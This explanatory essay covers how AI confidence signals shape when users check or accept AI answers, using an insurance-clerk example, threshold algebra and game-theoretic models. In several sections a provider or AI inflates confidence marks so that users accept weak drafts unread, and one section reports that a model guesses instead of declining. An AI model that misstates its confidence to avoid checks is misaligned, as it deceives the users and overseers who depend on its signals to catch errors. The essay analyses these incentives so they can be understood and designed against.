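# AI uncertainty as a strategic signal in repeated human-AI decision support

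## The problem of when to check an AI's answer

AI decision support software proposes an answer to a person, who then makes the decision. The person can act on the answer at once or take time to check it first, so many systems show how likely each answer is to be right. Psychologists, computer scientists and economists have studied what people do with this information, a question that changes when the same person uses the same system hundreds of times.

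Suppose a clerk at a travel insurer handles claims all day for lost suitcases, cancelled flights and hospital bills from skiing holidays. An AI system reads each file and drafts a decision to pay or refuse, and the clerk's screen shows a percentage next to the draft. She can approve the draft, or she can open the policy and the receipts and work out the decision herself, which is slow. The software is useful only if she approves some drafts without checking them, but her review adds nothing if she never checks any.

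The clerk is the *user* and the draft is the *answer*. The percentage is a *confidence signal*, which is anything the interface shows about how likely the answer is to be right, such as a number, a label, a phrase or highlighting. A *signalling rule* turns the AI's actual chance of being right about a claim into what the clerk sees. *Verification* is checking an answer before acting on it, which takes time or effort. *Blind acceptance* is acting on it without a check. This is often fine, because blindly accepting a correct draft saves time and harms nobody. But accepting a wrong draft can leave a family without money it is owed, or make the insurer pay for a suitcase its policy never covered, and the mistake may not surface until a customer complains.

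By the four-hundredth claim, the clerk has formed a habit, perhaps approving whatever shows 90% or more and opening the rest. A *reliance policy* is a rule for when to accept the AI's answer and when to verify it, given the signal and past experience. Hers is a *separating policy*, meaning that she accepts after a high-confidence signal and verifies after a low one. If she does this most of the time but sometimes lapses when busy, the policy is *near-separating*. Other clerks may start approving everything or stop looking at the percentage.

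### Trust, reliance and trust calibration

Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in Automation*, write that "trust is an attitude and reliance is a behavior." They define trust as the attitude that an agent, human or machine, will help a person reach her goals in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. Workload, self-confidence and lack of time all affect whether trust leads to reliance. A clerk with a low opinion of a system may still approve its drafts when the working day is almost over, so a manager who asks whether she trusts it will learn less than he hopes about how she uses it.

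How much people say they trust an AI can differ widely from how much they rely on it. In the interviews and think-aloud sessions behind *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026), students trusted human experts more than AI but relied on the AI more, apparently because they found it socially easier to turn to. Interviews with one group of students are weak evidence alone, but an experiment points the same way. In *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?* (Nizri, Azaria and colleagues, 2025), 150 people saw rain forecasts in one of five versions, then rated how likely they were to cancel an outdoor activity and how much they trusted the model. Decisions matched the forecasts most closely in the version that adjusted the probabilities for the way people misjudge very high and very low chances. Reported trust hardly differed between the versions, so a questionnaire about trust would have missed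 the effect.

Counting how often people follow the AI is not enough either. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, a review of 22 experiments, separate over-reliance, which is accepting incorrect advice, from under-reliance, which is rejecting correct advice. A person who relies appropriately can tell the two kinds of advice apart and acts on the difference. *Trust calibration* is the match between how far a user relies on the AI and how reliable it is, case by case. (Older work, that of Lee and See included, defines it for the attitude rather than the behaviour.)

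Suppose an AI system gets 80 of every 100 drafts right. A clerk who approves 80 drafts without opening them and checks the other 20, chosen at random, relies on the AI as often as it is right, but on average she will catch only 4 of the 20 mistakes. Her trust lacks what Lee and See call resolution, because it does not distinguish the claims the system handles well from those it handles badly.

### Calibrated signals

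The clerk needs the percentage to pick better files to check. A signal is *calibrated* when its stated probabilities match actual frequencies, so that answers marked 80% are right 80% of the time. Nizri and colleagues give the example of a miscalibrated model that forecasts a 90% chance of rain on days when it rains only 70% of the time. Someone who trusts the forecast expects one dry day in ten and gets three. Neural networks tend to be overconfident in this way, though statistical corrections exist. In their own rain model, Nizri and colleagues used one such correction to cut the average gap between stated probability and actual frequency from about 9 percentage points to under 1.

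Calibration alone does not make a signal useful. If the system that gets 80 drafts in 100 right shows "80%" next to every one, the signal is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help the clerk choose which files to open. If the system instead marks 80 of the drafts 90% and the other 20 drafts 40%, the signal is still calibrated, because 72 drafts in the first group and 8 in the second are right. But the 20 drafts with the low mark now contain 12 of the 20 mistakes. If the clerk opens those files and her checks never fail, she catches 12 mistakes for the same work that caught 4 before. She misses the other 8 because they have the same 90% mark as the 72 correct drafts in their group.

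A check also has to add new information. In *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration*, Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020) asked 72 online workers to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year from facts such as age and occupation, with help from a model of about the same skill. Some workers saw a well-calibrated confidence score, stated as how many times out of ten the model is right about similar people. The score helped them trust the model more where it was more reliable, but it did not improve the joint predictions. The researchers suspect that the workers had too little knowledge of their own to make up for the model's errors. Similarly, the insurance clerk may only repeat the AI's mistake by rereading the same form, and is better placed if verification includes, say, a call to the airline.

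### The clerk and the provider as players

In practice, the company that trains and sells the AI also picks the signalling rule that produces the percentage, and it has its own interests. Game theory, the mathematics of decisions whose results depend on what others do, gives us terms for this situation. The *players* are the clerk and the company, or provider. Each has *payoffs*, numbers that rank the outcomes. The clerk's payoffs rise with correct decisions and fall with time spent checking. A *strategy* is a complete plan for every possible situation, such as the clerk's reliance policy or the provider's signalling rule. A *best response* is the strategy that gives a player the highest payoff against what the other player is doing. The strategies form an *equilibrium* when every player is playing a best response, so no player can gain by changing strategy alone. This is a *signalling* game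 because one side has information the other lacks, here the chance that a draft is right, and sends a message before the other side acts.

Suppose some drafts are strong, and not worth the clerk's time to check, while others are weak and do deserve a check. The provider marks the strong ones "high" and the weak ones "low". The clerk's best response is the separating policy. Whether honest marking is a best response for the provider depends on how the provider earns its money. If its payoff rises and falls with the clerk's, time costs included, it gains nothing by mislabelling a draft, and the two strategies form an equilibrium. (A contract that only fined the provider for errors would not do. It would then mark everything "low" and leave the clerk to do the work.)

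If the provider instead earns a fee for each draft she approves, it does better by marking the weak drafts "high" as well, as long as she believes the mark. Honest marking then breaks down, even though the drafts are as good as before. Because every draft is marked "high", the mark carries no information, and her best response is to ignore it and treat each draft as average, approving them all if the average is good enough and opening them all if it is not.

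Repeated use lets the clerk learn from outcomes and gives the provider a reputation to protect. She can compare the marks with what happened, but only for drafts that she opened or that came back as complaints, so she learns nothing from mistakes that nobody discovers. An inflated mark earns the provider a fee today but may make her distrust every later mark. *The Confidence Game* (Arghal, Sarkar and Saeedi Bidokhti, 2026) models this trade-off with a user who is unsure of both the AI's honesty and its ability. After a confident failure, she has to guess whether the AI exaggerated its confidence or was unlucky.

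This game-theoretic framework fits real users imperfectly. In *The Human-AI Delegation-Verification Dilemma*, Hila (2026) objects that classical game theory assumes every player has beliefs and desires, which does not carry over to an AI system. Treating the company as the player largely avoids this problem. If the AI itself is the player, as in the model of Arghal and colleagues, it only needs to have acquired an objective in training, whether or not anyone intended it. Hila also points out that a game may have several equilibria and that the definition of equilibrium does not determine which one players reach. Hila prefers to think of equilibria as resting points, where a user keeps a strategy while enough of the AI's output is good and changes it once she comes to think the AI is unreliable. This is surely a more realistic description of a clerk with a queue.

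### Where the idea came from

Engineers studied this problem in cockpits and control rooms long before people faced it with chatbots. In 1997 Parasuraman and Riley described two errors: *misuse*, which is overreliance on automation, and *disuse*, which is neglect of it, commonly caused by false alarms. Lee and See give examples of both. The crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty did not intervene when an automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Operators in paper mills rejected automated controllers that could have helped them. One remedy was to show the machine's confidence moment by moment. McGuirl and Sarter (2006), in *Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids*, put 30 instructor pilots in a flight simulator with a neural network that helped them detect and handle icing. Half learned only how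 reliable the system was overall. The other half saw a continually updated confidence reading, had significantly fewer stalls from icing, and estimated the system's accuracy more precisely. The groups were small, at 15 pilots each, but stalls are a more objective measure than questionnaire answers. Confidence scores for machine-learning classifiers, like the one that Zhang and colleagues tested, apply the same remedy.

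The other source of these ideas is economics, as Arghal and colleagues describe. In 1982 Crawford and Sobel published the classic model of *cheap talk*, in which an informed sender can send an uninformed receiver any message with equal ease. A confidence percentage is such a message, since 95% is as easy to display as 60%. Crawford and Sobel showed that messages carry less information as the two sides' interests diverge, and eventually carry none. The same happens to the clerk's "high" marks when there is a fee for each approval. Also in 1982, Kreps and Wilson, and separately Milgrom and Roberts, showed how a player can build a reputation by imitating a particular type when its opponent is unsure what type it is. Sobel added in 1985 that a sender in a long relationship may communicate more honestly to gain credibility.

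### Uncertainty as a signal that shapes habits

In their position paper *Uncertainty is a Strategic Signal in Human–AI Decision Making*, Doula, Herzog, Wu and Mühlhäuser (2026) bring the two lines together. They argue that an AI system's displayed uncertainty is a move in a repeated game, and that over many rounds it shapes users' policy for accepting or verifying its answers. Each round of signal, response and consequence influences how the user responds in the next. As Arghal and colleagues observe, Doula and colleagues hold the signalling rule fixed, so only the user adapts. A pilot with 180 participants gives their account some initial support.

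People who use better models still have to decide when to check an answer. On AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge in fields such as law, health and business, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra is second only to Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in the share of questions it answers correctly. Yet Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reports that, at maximum effort, Astra guessed on 59% of the questions it could not answer correctly. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* defines this figure as wrong answers as a share of all responses that were not correct, which also include partial answers and questions the model did not attempt. The best model gets 79% of the questions right, so Astra must have given wrong answers to at least 12% of the whole test, or about one question in eight. The test leaves out questions that most models now find easy, so Astra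 would probably be wrong less often in ordinary work.

Declining to answer is the plainest signal of low confidence, and models differ enormously in how often they do it. Artificial Analysis puts the same rate at 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at medium effort and Gemini 4 Argon at high effort. Someone who works with either model can reasonably learn that its answers are usually right. If she then moves to Astra and keeps trusting answers as readily, she will accept many guesses.

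## Working out whether a single answer is worth checking

To decide whether to open a file, the clerk has to compare two expected costs. Let p be the chance that the draft is right and G the cost of accepting a wrong one. A check costs c and finds an error, if there is one, with probability d. If she accepts the draft unread, her expected cost is (1 − p) × G. If she checks it, she pays c for certain, and she still loses G when the draft is wrong and she misses the error, so her expected cost is c + (1 − p) × (1 − d) × G. Checking is cheaper when

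(1 − p) × d × G > c

The left-hand side is the loss that a check prevents on average. Solving for p gives the *acceptance threshold*, the chance of being right above which accepting beats verifying:

p* = 1 − c / (d × G)

Suppose that accepting a wrong draft is ten times as bad as having to do one check (c = 1, G = 10), and that the clerk's checks catch four errors in five (d = 0.8). A check on a wrong draft then prevents a loss of 8 on average, so p* = 1 − 1/8 = 0.875. The clerk should still check a draft with an 85% chance of being right, because 0.85 is below p*.

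The formula assumes that she can correct an error for free. If the correction cost a further 2, finding an error would save only 8 of the 10, and the threshold would drop to about 0.84. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) includes repair time in a model that counts everything in minutes. In its example, a worker needs five minutes on average to find an error and ten to fix it, while an error that slips through takes ten hours to unwind. Checking saves time on average unless the AI's error rate is below about 0.85%, so it is still worthwhile for an AI that is right 99 times in 100.

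### What the confidence signal is worth

Now suppose the system marks 70% of its drafts "high", of which 95% are right, and the other 30% "low", of which 60% are right. Overall, 84.5% of drafts are right, which is just under the threshold, so a clerk who cannot see the marks should check every draft. A clerk who can see them should use the separating policy, because 95% is above the threshold and 60% is well below it.

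| Policy | Cost from "high" drafts | Cost from "low" drafts | Expected cost per draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept everything | 0.35 | 1.20 | 1.55 |
| Check everything | 0.77 | 0.54 | 1.31 |
| Accept "high", check "low" | 0.35 | 0.54 | 0.89 |

Hullman, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making*, define the value of a signal as a rational decision-maker's expected loss without it minus the expected loss with it. Here that is 1.31 − 0.89 = 0.42 per draft. (A comparison with the 1.55 for accepting everything would flatter the signal, since a sensible clerk without it would check.)

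The gain comes entirely from saved time. The separating policy lets through an average of 5.9 errors per hundred drafts, compared with 3.1 if she checks everything. The 2.8 extra errors are a loss of 28, but skipping 70 checks saves 70, which leaves her 42 better off. A manager who counted only errors would conclude that the marks had made her work worse.

A signal doesn't help her if she would do the same thing whatever it showed. If the "low" drafts were right 90% of the time, both levels would be above her threshold of 0.875 and she would accept everything, even though the marks would still be calibrated and separate better drafts from worse ones. Different stakes can have the same effect. With G = 3, her threshold drops to 0.58 and she should accept even the "low" drafts. With G = 100, it rises to 0.9875 and she should check even the "high" ones. These marks help her only when the loss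 from a mistake is between about 3 and 25 times the loss from a check.

The cost and quality of checking matter in the same way. With G back at 10, she should stop checking altogether if a check costs more than 3.2 or if her checks catch fewer than one error in four, and the marks are then useless to her. The people in Zhang and colleagues' income experiment may have been in this position, since they had a calibrated score but knew too little themselves to correct the model. The marks are worth most, about 0.59 per draft, when a check costs 1.24. At that cost, a clerk without marks would do equally well by checking every draft or accepting every draft.

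People need different thresholds for checking an answer, depending on how burdensome checking is and how much errors matter to them. In the model of *Recommendations with Costly Verification* (2026), where a platform recommends a premium product, consumers who can check easily do so, and those who find checking burdensome accept the recommendation without checking if they prefer that to rejecting the product. A calibrated probability suits such a mixed group because, as Hullman and colleagues explain, people can use the same number while weighing errors differently.

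They add that this is safe only if the user has no relevant information that the AI lacks. Suppose the clerk remembers that a certain clinic has sent forged bills before. The right figure for that clinic's claims is then lower than 95%, and if she sticks to the mark, she will accept drafts she should check.

### Checking skill and sudden switches

So far the AI has always drafted first, and a check has been all or nothing. In *Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026), the worker chooses the probability of delegating a task to the AI and, for delegated tasks, a verification effort s between 0 and 1.

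The clerk's fixed d becomes a *detection function*, which gives the chance of catching an AI error at each level of effort. A common form is 1 − e^(−αs), where s is effort and α is skill at checking. With no effort the worker catches nothing, and each further bit of effort adds less than the one before. A worker with a higher α catches more errors for the same effort. After catching an error, the worker redoes the task by hand, which takes the full effort of manual work and carries the usual chance of a mistake. The parameter β measures how efficiently the worker does manual work.

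Huang and colleagues prove that the worker's best choice takes one of three forms: manual work without the AI, pure delegation (accepting everything without checking), or delegation with some checking. The worker's payoff is linear in the probability of delegating, so there is no gain from delegating only some of the time. The worker should always delegate if delegation with the best level of checking is even slightly better than manual work, and never delegate if it is slightly worse. A tiny difference in skill can therefore switch a worker between always and never delegating.

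In their numerical example, which uses a similar detection function, the AI gets 65% of tasks right and the worker 75%. By their formulas, a worker with an efficiency of 0.8 does everything by hand if her checking skill is just under 0.35. Just above that level, she delegates everything and puts in about three quarters of the maximum checking effort, which catches about 35% of the AI's errors. At the border between pure and verified delegation, effort instead rises smoothly from zero, unless the first bit of checking is especially burdensome or unproductive.

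The worker's choice can harm the institution even if she reasons perfectly, because their stakes differ. In the example, the difference between success and failure is worth 14 to the worker and 26 to the institution, which bears only 30% of the cost of her effort. A worker with an efficiency of 0.72 and poor checking skill gets 3.1 whether she works by hand or delegates without checking. The institution gets 7.08 if she works by hand and 4.90 if she delegates. If she were slightly less efficient, she would prefer to delegate, and the institution would lose nearly a third of what it gets from her work.

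A more accurate AI can also lower the institution's payoff. If the AI's accuracy rises from 65% to 70%, a worker with an efficiency of 0.8 and poor checking skill switches from manual work to blind delegation, and the institution's payoff falls from 7.2 to 6.2.

The insurance clerk is in a similar position if she bears only 2 of the 10 that a mistake costs. Her own threshold is then 0.375, so she also accepts the "low" drafts, and the full cost per draft rises from 0.89 to 1.55.

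In Huang and colleagues' model, AI lowers the value of work below its manual level only if the AI is less accurate than the worker. If the AI is cheaper and at least as accurate, their formulas imply that the institution gains from delegation even if nobody checks the AI's work, though it may miss the gains from good checking. The warning therefore applies mainly to tasks that people still do better.

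There is little evidence from real work. Huang and colleagues applied the model to one clinician's readings of 38 X-ray cases. The clinician matched the experts on all 14 conditions in 44.7% of cases when working alone and in 39.5% with the AI's help, while the AI alone matched them in 36.8%. These figures imply that the clinician caught only 9% of the AI's errors, and under the model such a clinician should work without the AI. The researchers present this as an illustration of how to estimate the model's parameters. They also left out cases in which the clinician overrode a correct AI reading, because their model does not include that mistake.

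### Do people use thresholds?

No clerk does this algebra for each file, but the model assumes only that she acts roughly as if she did. This assumption has some support. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022) proposes that people overrely on AI less often when a right answer matters more to them or takes less work to find. Lijo cites its experiments as evidence that people weigh the effort of checking against the stakes.

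*Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025) reports a fact-checking experiment in which 1,501 people each judged 30 statements, each shown with a calibrated probability from OpenAI's GPT-4o that it was true. Participants spent about 40% less time on a statement when the AI's figure was 100% than when it was 50%. That fits the model, but their judgements were often poor. When the AI's figure was below 33% or above 69%, they would have done better on average by following it. The main cause was overconfidence in their own information. Of the statements they rated as definitely false, 29% were true.

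The threshold formula leaves out this danger because it has no term for checks that turn a right answer into a wrong one. If the clerk's checks overturn one right draft in twenty, and each such mistake also carries a loss of 10, her threshold falls from 0.875 to about 0.82. Without the marks, she would then do better to accept every draft than to check every draft.

How much people check also depends on how the screen presents uncertainty, which the formula leaves out. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) gave 192 people hard medical questions with AI answers, half of which were wrong. Showing a separate uncertainty score for each step of the AI's reasoning made participants less likely to search the web or open the links provided. They relied on the scores instead, but their answers did not become reliably more accurate.

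A more serious doubt is whether people still consider the consequences of a mistake once they can ask an AI. They normally decline to answer more often when errors have worse consequences. In the first study of *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), 314 people were asked six difficult questions about films, and those who could consult an AI tool almost never declined to answer. The effect persisted when the advice was wrong and when participants earned money for accuracy. Declining to answer differs from checking, but both are ways to avoid a serious mistake.

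An AI reviewer came closest to following a threshold. Lijo had it check figures in AI-drafted financial briefs and gave it the drafter's error rate. It switched between checking and not checking near the break-even point. When Lijo understated the error rate tenfold, the number of figures it checked, out of nine in each brief, fell by seven, and it missed an error in 22.5% of the briefs. Given the true rate, it missed none. But Lijo gave the reviewer the costs in its prompt, whereas a clerk has to guess them.

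People thus respond to confidence and costs, but too unevenly for the threshold to describe their behavior well. The threshold is still a useful benchmark because, as Hullman and colleagues point out, nobody can expect to do better than a rational decision-maker with the same information. With these marks and checks, no clerk can get her expected cost below 0.89 per draft unless she has other information about the claims.

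The benchmark also measures the expected cost of each kind of lapse, which researchers can use to compare real users. Accepting a "low" draft unread has an expected cost 2.2 higher than checking it, while checking a "high" draft has an expected cost 0.6 higher than accepting it. A near-separating clerk who accepts one in five "low" drafts unread has an expected cost of 1.02 per draft, still below the 1.31 she could achieve without the marks.

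The losses from mistaken beliefs about the AI are lopsided in the same way. In Lijo's model, when finding an error takes five minutes on average, a worker who thinks a fairly unreliable AI errs a tenth as often as it does saves about 12 minutes of her own time per task, but the overall loss is 33.5 minutes once she or someone else has dealt with the extra errors. If she thinks it errs ten times as often as it does, she loses only about 7 minutes.

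## Setting up the repeated game: signal, response and consequence

A clerk who misjudges the AI's error rate can correct her estimate only from what happens after each draft. She may find an error, hear from an angry customer, lose part of a bonus or notice nothing. A model of repeated use therefore has to include what follows a decision as well as the decision itself.

In the framework of Doula and colleagues, the interface shows an answer with an uncertainty signal, and the user accepts the answer or spends resources to verify it. What they call "policy-shaping consequences" then change how the user responds next time. As Arghal and colleagues describe the framework, whether the signal shapes behaviour depends on the feedback and payoffs that the interface attaches to it.

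Suppose the clerk sees a "low" mark on a claim for a lost suitcase and accepts the draft unread. She then learns that the draft was wrong and loses ten points, which makes her a little more likely to open the next "low" draft. The feedback teaches her about "low" drafts, and the lost points give her a reason to care. If she saw only a monthly total, she could not tell which habit had lost her the points. If she got feedback without points, she might learn that "low" drafts are often wrong but keep accepting them because somebody else bears the loss.

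Doula and colleagues use *per-item feedback*, so the user learns after every decision whether the AI was right, whatever she chose. Few workplaces offer this. In Arghal and colleagues' model, the user sees how the AI performed only if she delegates the task, as a programmer does when she hands a feature to a coding agent. The insurance clerk, by contrast, learns mainly from the drafts she checks. If the accuracy of "high" drafts fell from 95% to 80% and she never opened them, she might not notice for months.

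### Near-separating policies

The clerk's reliance policy in a given round is the probability that she accepts a "high" draft unread and the probability that she accepts a "low" draft unread. Under the separating policy, these are 1 and 0. The consequences of each round may change either probability.

Doula and colleagues write that the repeated steps characterize "near-separating reliance regimes". Their abstract does not define the term, and Arghal and colleagues report that the paper does not characterize equilibria, so a near-separating regime should not be taken for an equilibrium. The word "separating" comes from the theory of signalling games, where it describes the sender. According to MIT OpenCourseWare's lecture slides *Cheap Talk* (2024), messages fully reveal what the sender knows in a separating equilibrium, reveal nothing in a pooling equilibrium, and reveal part of it in a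 semi-separating equilibrium. When the signalling rule is fixed, the sender makes no choice, so "separating" has to refer to the user's responses.

One way to make "near" precise is to allow the clerk a lapse rate ε, the share of "high" drafts she needlessly checks and of "low" drafts she accepts unread. With the costs from the running example, her expected cost per draft is

0.89 + 1.08 × ε

A clerk without marks can do no better than 1.31, so the marks help as long as ε is below about 0.39. A clerk who sees them can make the wrong choice on more than a third of the drafts of each kind and still do better than a perfectly consistent clerk who cannot.

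### A fixed signalling rule

Doula and colleagues have good reasons to hold the signalling rule fixed. A company normally calibrates its model before release, and the software then applies the same formula to every claim, so the percentage on the next draft doesn't depend on whether the clerk accepted the last one. A fixed rule also makes an experiment easier to interpret. If people check more under one set of payoffs than under another, the marks can't be the cause, because they were the same under both.

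Because the provider does not choose the rule, the model cannot explain where informative marks come from, or whether the provider would keep them if it could earn more with others. Answering these questions requires letting the provider choose the rule, and the answers then depend on whether it can commit to its choice.

### A sender who commits to a rule

*Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) studies a sender who commits to a signalling rule in advance and shows it to the receiver. In its example, a prosecutor wants as many convictions as possible, and a judge convicts when guilt is at least as likely as innocence. Both know that 30% of defendants are guilty. If the prosecutor's investigation always revealed the truth, the judge would convict 30% of defendants. He does better with an investigation that incriminates every guilty defendant and three in seven of the innocent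 ones. Half of those it incriminates are then guilty, which just meets the judge's threshold, so she convicts 60% of all defendants. She knows how the investigation works but still cannot do better than convict those it incriminates.

The same arithmetic applies to the clerk. Suppose she bears the full cost of errors, so her threshold is 0.875, and the provider earns a fee for each draft she accepts unread. As before, 70% of the drafts are strong (right 95% of the time) and 30% are weak (right 60% of the time). If the provider marks all the strong drafts and 7 in 11 of the weak ones "high", exactly 87.5% of "high" drafts are right. She is then indifferent between accepting and checking them, so she accepts them under Kamenica and Gentzkow's assumption that an indifferent receiver does what the sender prefers.

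| Provider's marks | Drafts she accepts unread | Her expected cost per draft |
|---|---|---|
| Honest marks | 70% | 0.89 |
| The most profitable rule, announced and kept | 89% | 1.31 |
| Free choice of mark for each draft | None | 1.31 |

Under the most profitable rule, the marks are worth nothing to her, because she would also pay 1.31 without them. Yet the provider could print "87.5%" on the "high" drafts and "60%" on the rest, and both figures would be perfectly calibrated. If the provider is free to choose each mark, it calls every draft "high". She then ignores the marks and checks every draft, and the provider earns nothing. The provider therefore benefits from being able to commit to a rule.

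Kamenica (2019), in *Bayesian Persuasion and Information Design*, observes that the justification for assuming that a sender can commit varies a lot between applications. A school, for instance, may know each student's ability before it chooses how to grade, but it is still in the position of a committed sender if its grading policy is public and it has many students. An AI provider that documents how it computes its marks and applies the method to thousands of claims is in a similar position.

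Checking a sender's past forecasts can substitute for the sender's commitment to a signalling rule. In *Calibrated Forecasting and Persuasion*, Jain and Perchet (2024) study a receiver who doesn't know the sender's rule and compares past forecasts with what happened. The receiver takes the forecasts at face value while they pass this calibration test and stops following them when they fail. In their example, the weather has an 80% chance of staying the same from one day to the next. Over ten days, a forecaster who says 80% or 20% passes the test, and so does one who blurs this to 60% or 40%, but one who says 100% or 0% fails. They prove that if the penalty for failing is large enough, a well-informed sender can get the same long-run payoff as with full commitment. The test therefore makes forecasts credible but doesn't make them as informative as they could be.

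This argument does not fully cover the clerk's case, because Jain and Perchet assume that the receiver sees the true outcome in every round. The clerk does not see it for "high" drafts that she accepts unread, so she cannot run the test on them, though that is where she most needs it. Feedback on each item, or an audit of a random sample, would solve this problem.

Commitment also suits designers who choose what people see for those people's benefit. In *Calibrated Coarsening*, Dreyfuss and Hoong (2025) propose merging an AI's detailed signals into a few broad levels to offset human biases without deceiving anyone.

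All of this assumes that the user reads the signal correctly. *Learning to Persuade a Biased Receiver* (2026) drops that assumption. Its receiver responds to signals to a fixed degree that the sender doesn't know, anywhere from ignoring them to updating fully by the laws of probability. In a simple version, the clerk's estimate moves only part of the way from the overall average of 84.5% to the figure for the mark. She will accept honest "high" drafts only if it moves at least 29% of the way to 95%. Below that, she checks everything, however good the marks are. This bias is realistic, since people in Agarwal and colleagues' fact-checking experiment responded too little to the AI's predictions.

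### A sender who cannot commit

Hasani Balyani, Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues (2026), in *Truthful AI Advisors*, argue that cheap talk is the better model for advice from large language models, because an LLM gives its advice after seeing the case and cannot bind itself to a signalling policy that an outsider has verified. *Make an Offer They Can't Refuse* (2025) describes the resulting problem for a single conversation. Any assurance that a speaker follows an honest rule is itself only a message, so the listener needs another assurance to back it up, and so on. People tend to dismiss a claim to be "100% honest" as empty talk.

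Crawford and Sobel showed in *Strategic Information Transmission* that when the two sides' interests are close enough for cheap talk to carry information, the sender reveals only which of several ranges the truth lies in. Hasani Balyani and colleagues use a version with exact numbers. Suppose an AI knows what share of a claimed sum the policy covers, with every share from 0 to 1 equally likely. The clerk wants to pay exactly that share, while the AI wants her to pay that share plus b. In equilibrium, each range is 4b longer than the one below it.

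If b is 0.12, there can be at most two ranges, from 0 to 0.26 and from 0.26 to 1. The clerk pays the midpoint of the range she hears, 0.13 or 0.63. When the true share is 0.26, the AI would like her to pay 0.38, which is equally far from both payments, so it is indifferent between the two messages. Below that share it prefers the lower payment and above it the higher one, so it reports the range truthfully. It could not credibly report an exact share, because if the clerk believed the report, the AI would gain by adding 0.12. If b is 0.01, there can be up to seven ranges, and if b is 0.25 or more, the messages carry no information. The language models that Hasani Balyani and colleagues tested revealed far more than this theory predicts.

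The experimental design in Frechette (2017) varies the sender's commitment from none (cheap talk) to full (Bayesian persuasion). The sender first chooses a rule for sending messages, which the receiver sees, and can then secretly revise it after learning the truth. The receiver gets the message from the original rule with probability ρ and from the revised rule otherwise, so the game is cheap talk at ρ = 0 and Bayesian persuasion at ρ = 1.

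Partial commitment can be enough to keep the clerk's trust. Suppose the provider announces a rule for marking her drafts but applies it only with probability ρ, and otherwise marks the draft "high" whatever its quality. The clerk will trust a "high" mark as long as no more than 7 in 11 weak drafts carry one, so ρ must be at least 4/11, or about 36%. At or above that level, the provider can adjust its announced rule to still have the full 89% of drafts accepted unread. Below it, too many weak drafts are marked "high" even if the announced rule is completely honest, and she goes back to checking everything.

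*Information Bargaining* (2025) distinguishes cheap talk from commitment by the receiver's not knowing the sender's rule in advance. By that standard, a confidence score that fixed code computes by a documented and audited method is close to commitment. A chatbot's "I'm fairly sure" is close to cheap talk, even if the company hasn't changed the model in months, because the user cannot know what the phrase stands for.

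### A designer who sets the user's payoffs

So far the clerk's payoffs have been fixed, and the designer has chosen only her information. Kamenica calls this *information design* and contrasts it with *mechanism design*, in which people's information is fixed and the designer chooses the game they play. Doula and colleagues use the term "repeated mechanism", which fits their framework because they fix the signalling rule and let the interface attach feedback and points to the user's choices.

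Payoffs need attention when the user bears only part of the loss from an error. The clerk who bears only 2 of the 10 has a threshold of 0.375, so accepting everything is in her own interest. Better marks or more training in reading them would not change her decision.

Now suppose the insurer deducts a penalty k for each error that gets past her. An error then costs her 2 + k, and a check prevents that loss with probability 0.8. She will check the "low" drafts, 40% of which are wrong, if

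0.4 × 0.8 × (2 + k) > 1

which means that k must be above 1.125. She will go on accepting the "high" drafts, 5% of which are wrong, if

0.05 × 0.8 × (2 + k) < 1

which means that k must be below 23. Any penalty between the two restores the separating policy. A penalty of 1 changes nothing, and one of 25 makes her check every draft, which brings the real cost per draft to 1.31 instead of 0.89.

The range is wide only because there are just two marks and they are far apart. The natural choice is a penalty of k = 8, which makes her bear the full 10 and returns her threshold to 0.875. If the provider later adds a mark for drafts that are right 80% of the time, she will correctly check them. With a penalty of 1.2, her threshold would be only 0.61, so she would follow the separating policy today but accept the new drafts.

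The penalty has to cover errors she checked and missed, or she could escape it by opening each file and glancing at it. It also has to allow for errors that are never discovered. If only one error in four is discovered, and she knows it, the range for k becomes 4.5 to 92. In a laboratory the experimenter knows every right answer and can catch every error, so a scheme that works there may be too weak in an office.

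Penalties also leave the clerk worse off. With k = 8, her expected cost per draft, counting her time and the deductions, rises from 0.31 to 0.89. The insurer can compensate her with a flat 0.58 per draft and still be 0.66 better off. The flat payment doesn't weaken the incentive, because she gets it whatever she does.

### Scoring beliefs and scoring choices

A penalty for errors is a simple *scoring rule*, a formula that awards points or money according to a decision or forecast and the outcome. The best-known scoring rules apply to forecasts. Suppose the clerk has to state the chance that a draft is right. The *Brier score* is the squared difference between her figure and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the draft is right and 0 if it is wrong. Lower is better. If she believes the chance is p and states q, the score she expects is

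p × (1 − q)² + (1 − p) × q² = (q − p)² + p × (1 − p)

The last term does not depend on what she states, so she minimizes her expected penalty by stating q = p. A scoring rule with this property is called *proper*. If she believes the probability is 60% and states 60%, her expected penalty is 0.24, compared with 0.33 if she states 90%. Without the square, the rule would not be proper. Her expected penalty would be 0.48 for stating 60% and 0.40 for stating 100%, so she would exaggerate.

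Users don't need to follow the algebra behind a scoring rule. The instructions in *Identifying level-k reasoning in repeated games* (2026) ask participants how likely another player is to choose each of ten plans. Participants start with 400 points and lose some for inaccuracy. The on-screen instructions say that truthful answers earn the most on average and that participants can skip the details.

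Other experiments score people's decisions. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), participants earned 10 Israeli shekels for each correct answer, with a guaranteed minimum of 20. This scheme rewards accuracy but deducts nothing for checking, so each person's threshold for checking depends on how much she minds the extra effort, which the researcher does not know. Deducting points for each check would help the researcher estimate where the threshold should lie.

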